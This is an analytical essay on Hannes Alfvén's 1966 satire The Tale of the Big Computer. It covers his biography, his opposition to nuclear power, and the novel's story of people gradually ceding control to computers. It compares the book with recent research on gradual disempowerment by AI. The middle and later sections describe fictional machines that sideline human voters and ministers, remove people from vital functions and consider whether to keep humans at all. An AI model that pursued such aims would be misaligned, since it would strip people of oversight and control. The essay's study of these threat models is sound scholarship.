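# Hannes Alfvén's The Tale of the Big Computer (1966)

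## Hannes Alfvén and the writing of the book

*The Tale of the Big Computer* is a short satirical novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén (1908–1995). Bonniers of Stockholm published it in late 1966 as *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen*, under the pen name Olof Johannesson. It is written as a history from the far future, whose narrator recounts how computers came to run human society and later stopped needing people. Alfvén was then 58 and a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. He received the Nobel Prize in Physics four years later.

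### An outsider in his own field

A plasma is a gas whose atoms have partly broken up into charged particles, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. The northern lights are an example. In 1942 Alfvén worked out that the magnetic field and the matter in a conducting fluid such as a plasma can move together in waves, which nobody had suspected. Physicists now call these Alfvén waves. He had combined the theory of electromagnetism with the mechanics of fluids, and Pease (1995), in *Obituary*, credits him with founding the resulting science, magnetohydrodynamics.

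Recognition came slowly. In an obituary available on MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, Alfvén's colleague Carl-Gunne Fälthammar recalled the objection of some critics that if the waves existed, James Clerk Maxwell would have found them himself. Maxwell had formulated the equations of electromagnetism in the nineteenth century. In 1948 Alfvén lectured in Chicago with the nuclear physicist Enrico Fermi in the audience. According to the geophysicist Alex Dessler's simplified version, which appears in the biographical entry *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta*, Fermi nodded and said "Of course", and the next day the whole world of physics said the same.

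His theory of magnetic storms and auroras met more resistance. Alfvén held that electric currents flow down along the Earth's magnetic field lines into the atmosphere. Sydney Chapman, the leading authority, had an elegant theory without such currents, and in 1939 the main American geophysical journal rejected Alfvén's paper because it disagreed with Chapman's calculations. Alfvén published it in a Swedish series that few people abroad could get. Satellites measured the downward currents in 1974, according to *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta*.

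Some of Alfvén's other dissenting views fared less well. He rejected the Big Bang until he died, a challenge Pease judged "perhaps not wholly successful". When *American Scientist* printed his recollections in 1988, its editors warned readers that he was defending a theory of cosmic rays "now rejected by virtually all working astrophysicists", according to Science Frontiers' *Memoirs Of A Dissident Scientist* (1988). His victory over Chapman is therefore no reason to trust his views on reactors or computers.

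### The critic of nuclear technology

Alfvén's best-documented public criticism of technology concerns nuclear energy, and most of it came after the book. In 1966 he was still on Sweden's Atomic Energy Board, where he served from 1956 to 1968, and he advised the government on science from 1961 to 1967. Anshelm's history of the Swedish nuclear waste debate, *Från energiresurs till kvittblivningsproblem* (2006), counts him among the people who built up the reactor programme. The nuclear industry's own waste company commissioned that history.

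In those years Alfvén opposed nuclear weapons, which Sweden was considering acquiring. By Pease's account, Alfvén's arguments helped persuade the public that conventional forces offered better security, even with the Soviet Union close by. He also came to object to a particular Swedish reactor design and its evident connection with weapons, and he eventually resigned from the Board over it.

Alfvén broke openly with the Swedish government in 1967, the year after the book, when he denounced the national research programme for spending too little on fusion. Fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei, which happens in the Sun, and plasma physicists like Alfvén hoped to harness it. "My work is no longer desired in this country," he said. MacTutor's *Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén* makes clear that he was having trouble getting money for this work himself, so the complaint was partly personal. He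 was also objecting to too little nuclear research of one kind, which is far from opposing nuclear power. He spent two months in the Soviet Union considering an offer there, then took a post at the University of California, San Diego. After making his peace with the Swedish government, he divided each year between California and Stockholm.

His campaign against fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that drives every commercial reactor, began with an open letter to the government in August 1970, some months before he collected the Nobel Prize. In June 1972 the United Nations held its first conference on the environment in Stockholm and gave him no place on the programme. He spoke instead at Folkets forum, a parallel event, and the newspaper *Expressen* printed the lecture. More articles and speeches followed in 1973. Taken together, they make one argument:

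1. Reactors yield radioactive waste in quantities that could poison the whole Earth, and the plutonium is more worrying still. Alfvén wrote this in August 1970. In 1973 he added that earlier discussions had concerned a few reactors, whereas the new plans meant mass production.
2. The waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. No responsible geologist can guarantee an underground store for that long, he said in June 1972, because nobody can have any experience of one.
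3. Safety also depends on how people behave. In 1972 he listed the conditions: critical devices must work, people in key positions must follow every instruction, nobody may sabotage a plant or hijack a transport, and no riot, guerrilla campaign, revolution or war may reach a region with a reactor or a repository. "No Acts of God can be permitted," the passage ends, as Beyond Nuclear's *Nobel Laureate, Hannes Alfven of Sweden, 1972* gives it.
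4. It is wrong to leave such a burden to later generations. In the 1972 lecture he called it unbearable. In 1973 he wrote that every meal cooked with nuclear electricity also cooks a lethal dose of waste for people not yet alive.
5. Sweden should therefore stop. In the summer of 1973 he called for an immediate moratorium, to last until the waste and safety problems had solutions.

The defenders of nuclear power answered the claim about quantity with figures for volume, many of which Anshelm collects. An engineer at the power company Sydkraft said that an ordinary oil tank would hold all the liquid waste up to the year 2000. Dag Jugnell, a chief engineer at the state power company Vattenfall, said a century's output would fit in a large office building, and the physicist Bengt Svensson said the whole world's high-level waste up to 2000 would fit in a sports hall. These estimates may have been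 sound, but they don't address the premise, which was about how poisonous the material is.

The engineers planned to store the waste by melting it into glass, sealing the glass in stainless steel and burying it in the Swedish bedrock. Some of them called the problem solved, while others called it a moderately difficult engineering task and said there was plenty of time to improve the method. In 1975 a group of 702 nuclear engineers assured the government that several methods had already given good results in trials. Alfvén doubted both the steel and the rock. He warned in 1973 that the cylinders might corrode without constant cooling and supervision, and he liked to stop on drives through the countryside to show visitors the cracks in the granite. When it was argued in 1972 that the industry had worked harder on its waste than any other, he replied that great effort spent on an insoluble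 problem is no sign of a solution.

That reply depends on the problem being insoluble, but he had shown only that nobody could yet prove a store safe. The real disagreement was over how much proof a country should have before it builds, and the history supports his position. As late as 1970 Jugnell was estimating the storage time in hundreds of years, and the government appointed its first inquiry into the waste only in December 1972, the year Sweden's first commercial reactor started.

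The defenders had the least to offer on war, sabotage and human error. Anshelm finds that, with few exceptions, the engineers and politicians avoided the moral side of the question, although the head of Vattenfall guaranteed that the waste would not affect later generations. Burial in rock is a partial answer, since a sealed store might need no guards, but it covers only the last stage. Alfvén's list also included operating reactors, transport and the plants that reprocess used fuel.

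Their case was much stronger when they asked what would replace fission. Jugnell argued in 1972 that oil and coal also leave behind carbon dioxide and a disturbed climate that nobody can undo, while the nuclear industry at least keeps control of its waste. In *The Necessity of Fission Power* (Scientific American, 1976), the physicist Hans Bethe argued that if the United States had to have energy other than fossil fuel, no source but fission could make a major contribution before the end of the century. Alfvén hoped for fusion, but no fusion plant had sold any electricity by 2000. His premise about later generations is serious, but it counts against oil as well, and in his argument he compared fission with a clean source that did not exist.

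He still had a large effect. Parliament had approved eleven reactors unanimously and with little discussion, according to the Laka Foundation, and the industry wanted at least 24. In November 1972 Birgitta Hambraeus, a Centre Party member of parliament who drew heavily on Alfvén, challenged the programme in the chamber. In May 1973 parliament's industry committee heard Alfvén and then opposed any reactors beyond those already begun until the waste question was resolved. Parliament agreed, and several newspapers gave him the credit. Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power* identifies his speech to the Centre Party conference in Luleå as the turning point, but he gave it that summer, after the vote. Anshelm also points to causes unrelated to Alfvén, namely that the environmental movement was growing and the first reactors were just coming into use.

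Alfvén's statements on what scientists owe the public come later still. From 1970 to 1975 he was president of Pugwash, the international conferences at which scientists discuss disarmament. In January 1981 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers who work on nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes only" sit comfortably on the coat-tails of their colleagues in weapons research and share the prestige and the money. Humanistische Union (2026) reprints the passage in German. The charge fits his own past fairly well, since he had begun as an advocate of peaceful nuclear energy and had spent twelve years on the Atomic Energy Board.

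Alfvén (1988) said more about the positive duty in *La nouvelle pensée opposée à l'ancienne*, which held up the doctors who campaigned against nuclear war as a model. They could do nothing for the victims of such a war, so their Hippocratic oath obliged them to tell everyone beforehand what it would be like. He also wanted honest language, arguing that nuclear arms have little to do with defence and that their cost therefore belongs in the budget of a Ministry for the Massacre of the Civilian Population. He would have liked to watch a parliament debate how many billions to give it.

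### From bedtime story to future history

The book appeared four years before Alfvén's open letter against fission. But Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay that shares the novel's title, describes him as already well known in 1966 for his work on disarmament and his criticism of Swedish energy policy. By then he had spent ten years on the Atomic Energy Board and five as a government adviser, and it seems likely that the officials and committees in the satire draw partly on that experience.

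According to Triple Canopy, Alfvén's daughter Inger, also an author, suggested that he write a story. She wanted something new to read to her five-year-old son Gabriel, who had heard enough of Winnie the Pooh. A. A. Milne had written the Pooh stories for his own son, she reasoned, so Hannes could write one for his grandson. He had an idea at once and started writing, but the draft he showed her didn't work. The subject suited adults better than children, and the dialogue was flat and scientific. In it, two male engineers and a red-lipped woman, whose job the draft never mentioned, debated where society was heading. Inger told him to rethink the whole format and approach the story from another angle.

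Alfvén accepted the criticism. He dropped the conversation and presented his vision of the future as a retrospect, a device he remembered from an old and unsuccessful German novel, and finished the book within a few summer months. The change removed the bad dialogue and also allowed a historian looking back to treat each step as settled and sensible, with no character present to object.

Alfvén used a pseudonym to keep his science fiction separate from his scientific writing. He had read George Orwell and Aldous Huxley, and he disliked how carelessly such writers moved between science and science fiction, so that readers could hardly tell the two apart. He also had a practical reason to separate them in 1966, because Bonnier published his popular book on cosmology and antimatter under his real name that year, as the bibliography in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Johannesson, Olof*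 shows. The pseudonym did little to hide his identity, since Olof was his second given name and his father was called Johannes, making him "Olof Johannesson", or Olof, son of Johannes.

Bonniers released the novel in the late autumn, and reviewers immediately suspected a pseudonym. The newspapers were full of guesses, according to the historian of ideas who proposed a new edition on the funding platform Manifund (2024). One critic suggested that an author with such wide knowledge and impeccable logic must have come out of a computer laboratory. The secret lasted a few weeks. Triple Canopy repeats a rumour that the publisher leaked the name to get people talking.

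The story starts with the formation of the Earth. Triple Canopy takes the narrator for a computer, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction for a computer or perhaps a human. The narrator explains that geology could not produce anything as subtle as a computer, so nature had to take a long detour through living things, ending with humanity. The first computers, which the book usually calls data machines (from the Swedish *datamaskin*), begin with calculations and then take over one part of society after another. Meanwhile, people connect to the network at home, then on the wrist, and finally through an implant in the nerves. When nearly everything runs automatically, the network fails all over the world at once in the Great Disaster. Nobody knows how to provide food or water without the network, and most of humanity dies within a year. The survivors rebuild their civilisation from archives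 and museums, and decide that it will be safest to keep people away from its most important functions. The computers learn to repair and reproduce themselves, and they solve society's remaining problems. In the narrator's day, they are considering whether to keep humans at all, perhaps out of nostalgia or as a reserve in case of another disaster.

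## How people hand control to computers in the book

In *The Tale of the Big Computer*, people hand power to computers one task at a time, usually for a sensible reason, and no machine seizes it. The narrator approves of each step on the basis of the Sociological Complexity Theorem, according to which human brains, alone or together, cannot organise a changing society.

### The Sociological Complexity Theorem

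The narrator's argument for the theorem, and for what follows from it, goes like this:

1. A good society is stable enough to avoid war and progressive enough to keep improving people's lives, because people who see no improvement revolt.
2. To organise it rationally, someone must study its condition, work out measures and carry them out, and all this takes time.
3. Where technology is advancing, conditions change before the measures take effect. The measures are then out of date and usually do harm.
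4. One brain is too slow to keep up. Many brains might be fast enough in principle, but they have to communicate by speech and writing, and organisations become less effective as they grow.
5. So people can't organise a progressive society, whether alone or together.
6. Computers are fast enough.
7. So a progressive society can be stable only with the help of computers.

The theorem proper is the fifth step, which concerns only human failure. The narrator adds the computers afterwards with hardly any argument.

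To explain the idea, the narrator compares society with the weather. Before computers, meteorologists could collect observations from enough stations, set up the equations and solve them for the weather three days ahead. But the solving took more than three days, so the forecast arrived after the weather. Computers fixed that. (In 1954 meteorologists in Stockholm had begun making regular forecasts on BESK, one of Sweden's first two computers.)

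Society faces the same race against time. A measure can help only if the government studies the problem, decides what to do and acts before conditions have changed too much for the measure to fit. The narrator estimates that a government needs at least five years to grasp a change in society and another five to act, or about ten years in total, and that technology has long since made conditions change too fast for that.

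The complaint about late laws is fair enough, but the theorem needs much more support than that. For one thing, unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about society can affect what it predicts by changing what people do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the standard example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, whatever the state of its finances. A faster computer doesn't solve this problem, because its published predictions become part of what it has to predict.

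The argument also assumes that somebody has to understand a society as a whole before anyone can organise it. Much of ordinary life works without such a person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI and society, gives the example of coffee. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas each do their part, mostly out of self-interest. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in 1945, arguing that prices carry knowledge no planner could collect. The narrator could answer that stability here means freedom from catastrophe, and that the same markets didn't prevent two world wars or a nuclear arms race. That answer is reasonable, but it limits the theorem to war and weapons rather than society in general.

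Computers shorten the time for analysis, but in the book they also affect C by making society change faster. Once computers propose improvements themselves, the managers' ideas no longer limit the rate of progress. After the government has gone, society develops "much more quickly". The number of offences grows so fast that total crime rises, and the country needs ever more complicated legal computers. The narrator reports all this as success and gives no reason why A should stay smaller than C.

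The book never gives the proof. The narrator calls it one of the finest achievements of the early Symbiotic age, the period in which people and computers depend on each other, but says that a detailed account would go beyond the scope of the book. A mathematical proof could show what follows from given speeds of brains, committees and inventions, but the speeds themselves would have to be measured, and they might change. The narrator's own comparison with flight is a reason for caution. The narrator says that people could never have flown without an engine because human muscles are too weak, but students at Southampton University had built a pedal-powered aeroplane that took off in 1961, five years before the book came out.

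The computer-run society then also breaks down in the Great Disaster, far more completely than any human society had. The narrator continues to accept the theorem and puts most of the blame on the people who were still involved.

### Four ways to keep a right and lose control

The book is much more convincing about how people come to hand control to computers than about the theorem that is meant to explain why they ought to. It helps to separate formal control, the right to overrule a machine, from effective control, the knowledge and means to do so.

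A managing director used to decide by guesswork, and a bad guess could ruin him. Now a computer forecasts the result of every course of action. If the forecasts for three options are a loss, a small gain and a large profit, he picks the large profit. He has to trust the figures because the calculation is too complicated for him to check. His only remaining task is to find the largest of the three numbers, which the computer can do in under a microsecond, so he leaves the decision to it when he goes on holiday. Later, computers read the technical literature for him, follow the markets and do the buying. Sellers then need computers too, because "only a computer could out-talk a computer". Eventually the computers also produce the proposals, and the manager's only remaining work is going on business trips.

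None of these steps is foolish. The manager becomes replaceable because his firm's only goal is the highest forecast profit, so his decisions require no judgment. If he had needed to weigh the profit against closing a town's only factory, comparing three figures would not have been enough to decide.

Special computers store the laws, take in the coded evidence and produce a sentence card about a second later. Convicts may appeal on the grounds of a wiring or programming error. They get the wiring diagrams, the coding records and a punched tape of everything the computer did during the trial, and a single indefensible error wins them a retrial. "Thus justice was guaranteed," the narrator concludes. But convicts can understand almost none of these records, because the tapes are a mile long, the lawyers have gone, and the laws no longer have to be simple enough for a lawyer to follow.

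The ministers are so busy staying in power that they have stopped following technology. Technicians propose a new computer to reorganise the administration and show them the wiring diagram. The ministers approve it without noticing that the machine will sit between parliament and the civil service and do the ministers' own work. When they find out, they try to get their power back, but none of them can program a computer. The machine receives a gilt frame, a crown and the inscription "H. M. Government Machine". Ministers may sign their names once on every mile of its tape, which then goes to the monarch in council. They may also tour the country making speeches about the machine's wise measures. Eventually other computers take over its functions, and the Government Machine is an empty shell with a tape punch inside.

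The narrator compares the government to the monarchy, saying that people kept the emblems of royalty after the king lost his power and now want to keep some symbol of government. Under the constitution Sweden still had in 1966, the king formally made the government's decisions in council, although ministers had long made them in practice. Formal power without effective power was therefore nothing new, and most Swedes probably thought it an improvement in the king's case. But voters could dismiss the politicians who took over the king's power, whereas nobody in the story can dismiss the machine that takes over from the ministers.

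Voters are the last to hand over control. Under Complete Freedom Democracy, every citizen sits in parliament through the teletotal, the home communication terminal. Everyone may speak, on parallel channels to save time, and then the teletotals ring to call everyone to vote. Computers prepare the proposals, and many citizens can't tell what the proposals would do, so a new rule lists the one the computers rate best as Proposal No. 1. Later, the teletotal gets an attachment called the automatic voter, which votes yes to No. 1 and no to everything else. Anyone who claims to understand a bill better than the computers may switch it off without penalty. The narrator counts this as more freedom than members of the old parliaments had, since they seldom dared to vote against their party.

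In principle, a majority could switch off their attachments one morning and pass Proposal No. 3. But the computers would have drafted that proposal too, and citizens would have little to judge it by except the analysis that ranked it third. The narrator also never explains what "best" means, whereas the manager knew that his computer ranked by profit.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. By that standard, the manager on holiday hasn't permanently lost anything yet, whereas the ministers have tried to recover their power and failed. The citizens are harder to place, because nobody in the book tries to outvote the computers. The survivors of the Great Disaster regain control for a time, but only after most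 of humanity has died.

### The compulsory minitotal

Citizens may switch off the automatic voter, but they must wear the minitotal, a small teletotal that replaces the wristwatch. It starts as a convenience. The wearer can block calls, while a link to the nearest radio station stays open for emergencies. The link also shows where the wearer is at any moment. This is so useful against crime that the minitotal becomes compulsory, and an alarm sounds if anyone tries to remove it. After a crime, the computers check who was nearby, usually find the culprit at once and pass sentence within seconds. A medical accessory, the hygitotal, sends the wearer's temperature, pulse and blood pressure to the health centres.

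To prevent crime, everyone takes a psychological test over the minitotal at intervals during the year. People with abnormal results take more tests, and anyone who seems likely to commit a crime is interned for treatment until daily tests show that the danger has passed. The narrator adds that this doesn't "commit the suspect in any way".

The narrator says a despot could have used the minitotal for "unspeakable oppression", and considers it fortunate that nobody invented it in the age of dictatorships. In the narrator's view, it carried no such risk because it arrived under the most perfect democracy ever. But the narrator then calls the minitotal a prerequisite for introducing that democracy, which contradicts this account because the minitotal must then have come first.

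The assurance would be weak even if the dates were in order. Democracy protects people from surveillance if voters can discover an abuse and stop it, but these voters let an attachment vote for them. The narrator gives much the same assurance to people who fear that the neurototal, an implant linking the nerves to the network, will lead to thought censorship. The narrator tells them that they live in a Complete Freedom Democracy and that the neurototal, unlike the minitotal, has an off switch.

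### What Alfvén was mocking

Sweden was acquiring computers when Alfvén wrote the book. The machines filled rooms, and only the armed forces, big companies and state agencies could afford them, as Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues (2024) explain in *Maktens maskiner* ("Machines of power"). These organisations often wanted computers in order to centralise. In the early 1960s the engineering firm Asea bought a powerful IBM computer to control materials and production from one place, partly to replace skilled workers. The growing welfare state and armed forces needed more tax revenue, and during the 1960s the authorities tried, without much success, to introduce tax computers in every county. The state railways set out to track all 50,000 of the country's goods wagons.

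*Datamaskin*, the word for "computer" in Alfvén's Swedish title, had become the usual term only in the late 1950s. In 1968 Professor Börje Langefors proposed shortening it to *dator*, on the model of *motor*. The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* adopted the new word a year later, and Alfvén's title soon sounded old-fashioned.

Alfvén's book appeared before the public argument about privacy, jobs and the vulnerability of computer systems, which broke out in the 1970s according to Kaijser and colleagues. They reprint a 1976 poem by an anonymous civil servant on a state course about computers, who complains of becoming a card in a data machine. Politicians were already interested in computers by 1966, though. Johansson's *Big Blue gets beaten* (1999) treats the first large Swedish computerisation project as a political controversy as well as a technical one.

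Most of the jokes are about people who reorganise things. The narrator traces schooling from the old cramming school through the "unity school" and the "basic school" to the "nullity school", where pupils needn't learn anything. All but the last are real stages, and Sweden passed its nine-year basic school law in 1962. Because the library computers hold all knowledge, there is no longer a gap between people who know things and people who don't. The reform matters to the handovers because it removes the people who might later have read the convict's tape.

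Health factories take in patients at one end as raw material and deliver healthy people at the other, with some unavoidable waste. The conveyor belt runs faster as the techniques improve. The narrator calls the removal of doctors and teachers a great step forward because they had always been quarrelsome and hard to organise. Administrators benefit from each reform. Workers, clerks and teachers retrain as programmers, organisers or maintenance staff, and the departments keep growing.

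People built the big cities without any help from computers, and future historians can't work out why. One theory is that people were too stupid to see what they were doing, another is that they were copying termites, and a third is that every civilisation has an urge to collect stone. City leaders said they wanted less noise and cleaner air, but they got the opposite, as the theorem would predict. Alfvén seems to mean his mockery of human planners as seriously as his mockery of the computers that replace them. Many of the narrator's criticisms of human planning are right, although the narrator's solution is wrong.

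### Licklider and Wiener

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already proposed a close partnership between people and computers in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on preparing to think, for instance by looking things up or plotting graphs.

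The book's mathematicians begin with the same arrangement, formulating the problems and interpreting the answers while the machines calculate. But Licklider's people keep setting the goals for as long as the partnership lasts, whereas in the book the computers gradually take over that role too. Licklider is closer to the narrator on how the partnership ends. He allowed that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred.

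Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried. In a 1960 *Science* article, he warned that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene before it finishes, so they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, as the computers in the book do at chess.

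Wiener and the narrator both start from the fact that computers are much faster than brains. Wiener concluded that people should take care before switching the machine on, whereas the narrator would let the machine decide. But speed matters less in the handovers themselves. The ministers couldn't have read the wiring diagram however long they spent on it. None of these resemblances shows that Alfvén had read either article.

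### Gradual disempowerment

The argument about gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues set out in January 2025 is closer to the book. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small, individually reasonable handovers to AI, without a revolt or a sudden seizure of power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and the army. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

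If AI comes to do the work better, firms and governments that insist on human labour and oversight will lose to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like states funded by oil today. Problems in one area also spread to others. Rich companies lobby governments and shape public opinion, and if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them. In the worst case, people can't influence anything important and may not even be able to feed themselves.

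Parts of the paper resemble a sober version of Alfvén's constitution. In the scenario it describes, democratic procedures survive but mean less. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law is. Legislation becomes too complicated for citizens to follow without a machine. All of this can happen without any human or AI planning it.

Critics have mostly asked who would end up with the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that somebody would still own the machines. Power would then collect in the hands of a few owners and officials, which would be bad but wouldn't disempower everyone. The notes put the chance of everyone losing out under AI that does what people intend at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by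 AI with the wrong aims. They also call it good for politicians to take advice from well-aligned AI, and perhaps a grave mistake to refuse it.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* raised the same point, asking how the shareholders lose their purchasing power and what stops a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people are starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods. The commenter asked for a simple caricature in which every step is plausible and power ends up with the AI systems. *The Tale of the Big Computer* is roughly that kind of caricature, but it doesn't meet the challenge because Alfvén leaves out the owners. The firms have managers and boards, but no shareholder ever collects the profits or gives an order.

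The book is a better argument against the view that obedient AI would be enough to keep people in control. David Duvenaud, interviewed in August 2025 about the paper he co-wrote, said people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what it's told. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion explained that this could happen because people's wishes conflict. An AI may respect someone's immediate wish not to rock the boat, or not to think too hard about something, and still leave that person worse off. The book's automatic voter is an example of such obedience, since it perfectly follows its owner's wish to avoid the nuisance of voting.

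Matthew Barnett raised a different challenge on the EA Forum, asking whether a peaceful decline in human power might be good. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and people don't generally regret it. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, as the Swedish king's did. Whether that difference undermines the comparison depends on how much the interests of AI systems count.

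In 2026 Jedlička objected that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow the process. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–12, the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to develop differently because their institutions differ. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so their example is evidence that people will resist, but not that they will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, but thought that AI-run surveillance and policing might prevent it. The objection applies more strongly to the book, where every country develops in the same way and only the official name of its democracy varies.

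Other work from 2026 extends the idea. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person involved throughout. In the book, the manager and his forecasting computer are such a team. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on whether people lose control over what they desire. By that test, the book's citizens seem well off until the Great Disaster, because they press a button and the goods arrive, although they can't change the arrangement.

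Kulveit and colleagues (2025) expect competition between firms and between states to push people to hand over control quickly. In the book, buyers' use of computers does push sellers to get their own, but most people hand over control because it's convenient, and the computers help to end war between states. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people lose influence once the economy and the state stop needing them. Before the Great Disaster, Alfvén's computers still depend heavily on people. The demand for programmers and maintenance men keeps growing, and these workers could stop the whole system, which no minister or voter can do. If Alfvén's story is plausible, being needed gives much more protection to the few who understand the machines than to everyone else.

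## The collapse, and why the computers stop needing people

In *The Tale of the Big Computer*, the Great Disaster starts as a nuisance. The teletotal goes dead one day, but this has happened once or twice before, so nobody worries. It comes back, reports faults in several places, shows confused pictures and falls silent again. People who order food get the usual acknowledgement, but nothing arrives. Then the teletotal stops for good, and the light and heating go off all over the world at almost the same moment. People joke about it with their neighbours for a day or two, but after that they are hungry and thirsty, and in cold countries they are freezing.

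### Why nobody can repair it

At first the factories, the power stations and most of the computers are in working order, and the computers lack only electricity. People disconnect the automatic controls at some power stations and get them running, along with the factories they supply. But the factories soon run out of raw materials, which used to come from other factories that are still idle, and the power stations then stop because they lack spare parts. To restart the whole system, someone would have to know which computer to switch on first and what signals to send, and only the computers could have worked that out.

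People can't go back to an older way of living either. Food comes from factories, and the few remaining farms are too mechanised to work without power. Knowledge is stored in the computers' memories, and even someone who managed to power one computer would struggle to get anything useful from it. People need firewood for their homes, but few own an axe or know how to use one, so they raid the museums and end up chopping with flint. Gardeners, anglers and hunters have the best chance of surviving, and relatively many people survive in the tropics, where they can eat wild fruit.

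A spreading failure of this kind was plausible in 1966. The previous November, a wrongly set relay at a power station near Niagara Falls had started a chain of failures that cut power to some 30 million people in Canada and the United States. Engineers restored it within about half a day because neighboring grids were still working and they knew how to restart their own. Alfvén's network covers the whole Earth, so there is no outside network to help restart it.

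The base on Mars survives the collapse on Earth. Supplies came from Earth each time the two planets were close, and a shipment meant to last about two years had just arrived. Because transport was always difficult, the designers had made the base as independent as they could. The staff enlarge the plants that make their food, and they hold out in misery until Earth recovers. They keep their technical knowledge and later pass it on to the people who rebuild.

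### Four explanations and no verdict

The survivors' historians never establish what caused the Great Disaster, because most of the evidence disappeared in the chaos. They do agree that the world had put its factories and deliveries under a few central computers for efficiency, and that such an elaborate system tends to oscillate, with each correction causing a new disturbance elsewhere.

The failure may have been an accident. Perhaps a central computer sent a faulty signal that cut its own power, so it couldn't send a correction. Or perhaps a small fault occurred at the edge of the network, and the central computers used other computers to help calculate a remedy, as they normally did. If they mistakenly used the ones that controlled the power supply, nothing was left to regulate it.

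Other historians blame the administrators. The civil service had spent years abolishing one occupation after another, until only organisers, programmers and maintenance staff were left, and it had to keep abolishing jobs to justify its existence. The narrator compares the officials to shipwrecked sailors whose rations are running out, each of whom knows that cannibalism is coming and that the first to object will probably be the first victim. Factions formed to fight over the central computers, and as they prepared, they put more and more factories under those computers' direct control. Their only weapons were signals sent through the network. The fight may have lasted less than a second, though the preparations must have taken a long time.

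A related theory in Alfvén's story rests on Parkinson's Law. In the 1950s the British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued, half in jest, that bureaucracies grow however much or little work they have. He reported that the number of Admiralty officials rose by more than three-quarters between 1914 and 1928, while the number of large warships in commission fell by two-thirds. According to the theory, society has to stop if a bureaucracy grows until everyone is a bureaucrat. Those who accept the theory call this event "the bureaucratic disaster".

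The narrator says that nobody has proved any of these theories, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's plot summary gives human intervention as the cause. The mistake is easy to make, because the narrator later treats the question as settled without any new evidence. A few chapters on, the narrator uses "the bureaucratic catastrophe" as an ordinary name for the event, and near the end states outright that the human lust for power caused it.

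### Removing people from the system

The Great Disaster killed a far larger share of the people than of the computers, so the new society has too few technicians to look after the machines. The survivors build maintenance units that find a fault, order a new part from the computer works and have it delivered, all without human help. This is easier than anyone expected, and people wonder why the old society never did it. They discover that somebody had proposed a bill for it long before the disaster, and conclude that a clique of bureaucrats sabotaged the bill to keep control of the computers.

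From then on, the principle is that no vital function may depend on people, because panicking people had neglected the computers and even smashed them, whereas computers never panic. The engineers who help build computers are the next to be removed, since they too might panic or go on strike. At first the survivors construct elaborate machines to build the ordinary ones. But engineers still have to build the elaborate machines, and the same problem will recur at every level until some machine can make others of its own kind.

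The supercomputer can reproduce itself. It consists of about a hundred of the most advanced computers, linked into a unit that also controls the supply of raw materials from the mines. It builds a hundred new computers and links them into a second supercomputer, which can then do the same. Alfvén doesn't explain how a machine could copy itself, but the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the principle in the late 1940s. The machine carries a description of itself, follows it to build another machine, and gives the new machine a copy of the description.

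The supercomputer is also the first machine to surpass the human brain on the "coefficient of combination", which has replaced the intelligence quotient. An ordinary modern computer scores somewhere between a dog and a person. But the symbiotic age ends because the computers can now reproduce, and so need nothing from people. People still depend on the computers for food, heat and everything else, and the narrator says they have become something like parasites.

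The survivors' reasoning is poor. People panicked after the network had failed, so their panic may explain why the collapse was so complete, but not why it began. If the cause was an accident, perhaps nobody was at fault, and automatic maintenance might not have helped, since repair units need electricity too. Removing people makes the most sense if ambitious factions really did fight, as only some of the explanations claim. Even then, the factions could wreck the whole world only because a few computers controlled it, and that centralisation is part of every explanation.

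The Mars base supports the same conclusion. Its people had the usual human failings, and it survived because it could feed itself. It was small and newly supplied, so it is weak evidence about how to organise a planet. Still, the obvious precaution would have been to build separate local systems, with stores of food, controls that worked by hand and books that could be read by daylight. This would have been somewhat less efficient. Power is less concentrated when the new society begins, mainly because so few people are left, but by the narrator's day the computers control all production and communications.

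The narrator's complaint about people has also changed. According to the Sociological Complexity Theorem, human brains were too slow, and computers could help with that. Now the narrator says that people's moral sense failed, so no amount of help would be enough. Alfvén later objected to nuclear reactors because they are safe only if people never fail. The survivors also worry that people will fail, and their solution is to remove them and keep the machines.

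### Do the computers want power?

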